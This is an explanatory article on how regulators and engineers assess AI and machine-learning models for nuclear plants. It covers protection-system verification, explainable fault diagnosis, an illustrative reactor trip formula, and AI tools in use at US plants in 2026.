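According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official named Dennis said in February 2025 that existing rules were more or less flexible enough for AI, but that verifying explainability and interpretability was more complicated. The agency was considering whether it needed a central guide on AI. According to slides on the NRC website, without guidance both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.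 The slides recommend discussing a proposal with the regulator before submitting it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in a series that presents good practices, technical advances and practical experience. The IAEA doesn't license power plants, so national regulators decide how much weight to give its advice.

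According to ASME's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, a subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers is also drafting a standard for judging the credibility of machine learning models. One question for the subcommittee is why these models need special treatment when engineers have fitted models to data for over a century. Part of the answer is that older models are easier to read. Engineers can usually inspect the few coefficients and stated limits of an old empirical formula for heat transfer.

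### Why British rules favour simple protection systems

A protection system shuts a reactor down when measurements reach dangerous levels. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* requires developers who use software for this to justify it in two ways. They must show "production excellence", meaning that they specified, designed and tested the software to high standards. They must also arrange independent confidence-building, in which people who did not supply the system thoroughly examine the finished product and assess its tests. This team should preferably use different methods from the developers, so that it doesn't repeat their mistakes.

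An independent team can check a short program by deriving the expected behaviour from the requirements, tracing each line of code, and proving that the shutdown signal appears whenever it should. With a neural network, the team can repeat the tests, retrain the network on the same data, and use a tool such as Reluplex to prove chosen properties. But retraining would probably produce different weights, and the difference wouldn't show whether either set was wrong.

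Many pressurized-water reactors already use a simple formula for this kind of decision. The reactor heats water as it flows through the core, and the formula sets the largest permitted temperature rise. This helps to keep the fuel below critical heat flux. Without its corrections for signal delays and uneven power, the formula has the form

$$\frac{\Delta T_{\max}}{\Delta T_0} = K_1 - K_2\,(T - T_0) + K_3\,(P - P_0).$$

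Here $\Delta T_0$ is the normal rise at full power, $T$ and $P$ are the water's average temperature and pressure, and $T_0$ and $P_0$ are their normal values. Engineers choose the constants $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ from detailed calculations of when the core would become unsafe, so the formula is a cautious, readable surrogate for those calculations.

With invented constants of 1.2, 0.03 per °C and 0.01 per bar, the reactor would normally shut down when the temperature rise reached 120% of its full-power value. If the water were 5 °C too hot and the pressure 5 bar too low, the limit would fall to

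$$1.2 - 0.03 \times 5 - 0.01 \times 5 = 1.0,$$

so the reactor would shut down at 100%. An independent reviewer can confirm that both changes point in the right direction, since hotter water and lower pressure bring the coolant closer to boiling.

A straight-line formula has to be cautious everywhere to be safe in the worst conditions, so it may shut down a reactor that was in no danger. A neural network could follow the true limit more closely and allow more power, but regulators would then have to accept a protection system that is much harder to check.

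### Explaining faults in a running plant

Explanation has a clearer purpose in plant monitoring, which is less critical than protection. A technician who receives a fault alarm needs to know which component to inspect, and may have to search for a long time if the alarm comes without a reason.

Idaho National Laboratory studied this problem with PSEG Nuclear, which operates the Salem plant in New Jersey. Its 2023 report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, concerns the circulating water system, which draws in outside water to condense steam from the turbines. Debris can block the condenser's water boxes. The researchers trained models to recognize this fouling from plant measurements, and used post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME to show which measurements had influenced a diagnosis.

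Such an explanation is useful but can leave the cause uncertain. Suppose the cooling water normally warms by 8 °C in the condenser. If debris cuts the flow by 10% and the heat stays the same, the water warms by about 8.9 °C. It warms by the same amount if the flow is normal and the condenser receives 11% more heat. A SHAP chart that highlights the temperature rise would fit both situations. The technician needs another measurement, such as the flow or the plant's power, to tell them apart.

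Argonne National Laboratory's diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, uses the conservation of mass and energy to check whether a system's sensor readings are consistent with each other. Different faults cause different checks to fail. In the following invented example, a hot stream warms a cold one in a heat exchanger. The hot stream has a flow meter at each end, and the energy check uses the one at the outlet.

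| Fault | Hot flow in = hot flow out? | Heat lost = heat gained? | Heat transfer as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet flow meter wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outlet flow meter wrong | No | No | Yes |
| Hot outlet thermometer wrong | Yes | No | No |
| Exchanger fouled | Yes | Yes | No |

The pattern of failed checks identifies the fault, so the checks also explain the diagnosis, and an engineer can repeat them with a calculator. The approach needs enough sensors to complete the balances, and it can't distinguish between two faults that produce the same pattern. It also works only for processes that engineers can describe with equations, whereas a learned model might detect a worn bearing from a pattern nobody has written down.

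Dave, Nguyen and Vilim of Argonne added a language model to this tool in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) and demonstrated the combination on a molten salt facility. The physics-based tool identifies the fault, while the language model describes the evidence and answers operators' questions. This division is sensible because an error in the description doesn't change the diagnosis. A fluent but wrong description could still mislead an operator, so the display should also show the failed checks.

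### What AI does in operating plants in 2026

The AI tools that US plants have adopted most openly do not control the reactor. In August 2026, the company Atomic Canyon and nuclear industry groups announced that their Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the US fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Plants that belong to the groups can use it to search large collections of documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one assistant that answers questions from regulations and technical reports, another that finds relevant events at other plants, and a third, for troubleshooting, that was still in development.

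The best explanation a search tool can give is a link to the original document, which a worker can read before acting. Nobody needs to understand the network that found the document, but the worker may still miss a relevant one if the tool fails to find it.

Other tools make numerical predictions, such as ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts a boiling-water reactor's thermal limits. These limits restrict how much power each part of the fuel may produce. Blue Wave AI Labs worked on the tool with the operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear, and the three companies won an IAEA innovation award for it (*Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*, Nuclear News, 2025). Better forecasts help engineers plan how to load and run the core. Once the reactor is operating, engineers can regularly compare the forecasts with the plant's own monitoring. This gives them direct evidence of accuracy,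 which surrogates for severe accidents lack because such accidents are rare.

### Which designs suit analysis, advice and protection?

For safety analysis, US rules could permit an opaque surrogate if engineers can connect it to an accepted simulator and include its error in the final margin. A Gaussian process or a small ensemble of networks could qualify. A formula or a sparse polynomial is easier to defend when it is accurate enough, because reviewers can check its trends against the experts' ranking and look for jumps between the test runs. Whichever surrogate they choose, engineers should use the simulator to confirm the cases closest to a safety limit.

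A model that advises operators should recognize unfamiliar conditions and show its uncertainty, and operators should have independent instruments to check it against. The three regulators' paper suggests that a plant owner who wants AI in a control room should first identify the existing standards for control rooms and software, then find where the AI doesn't fit them and add safeguards. Physics-based diagnosis is a strong candidate because its reasons are quick to check. A learned model can also be suitable, particularly for maintenance, where staff have time to inspect the equipment before they act.

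A fixed formula in conventional software has by far the clearest route to approval for use in a reactor's protection system. The regulators don't prohibit neural networks, but they warn that AI would be very challenging to justify where the consequences of failure are severe enough. A network could more plausibly adjust a reactor's normal operation within limits enforced by a separate, simple protection system. Engineers would then have to show that every output within those limits is safe, and that rapid changes between them are safe too.
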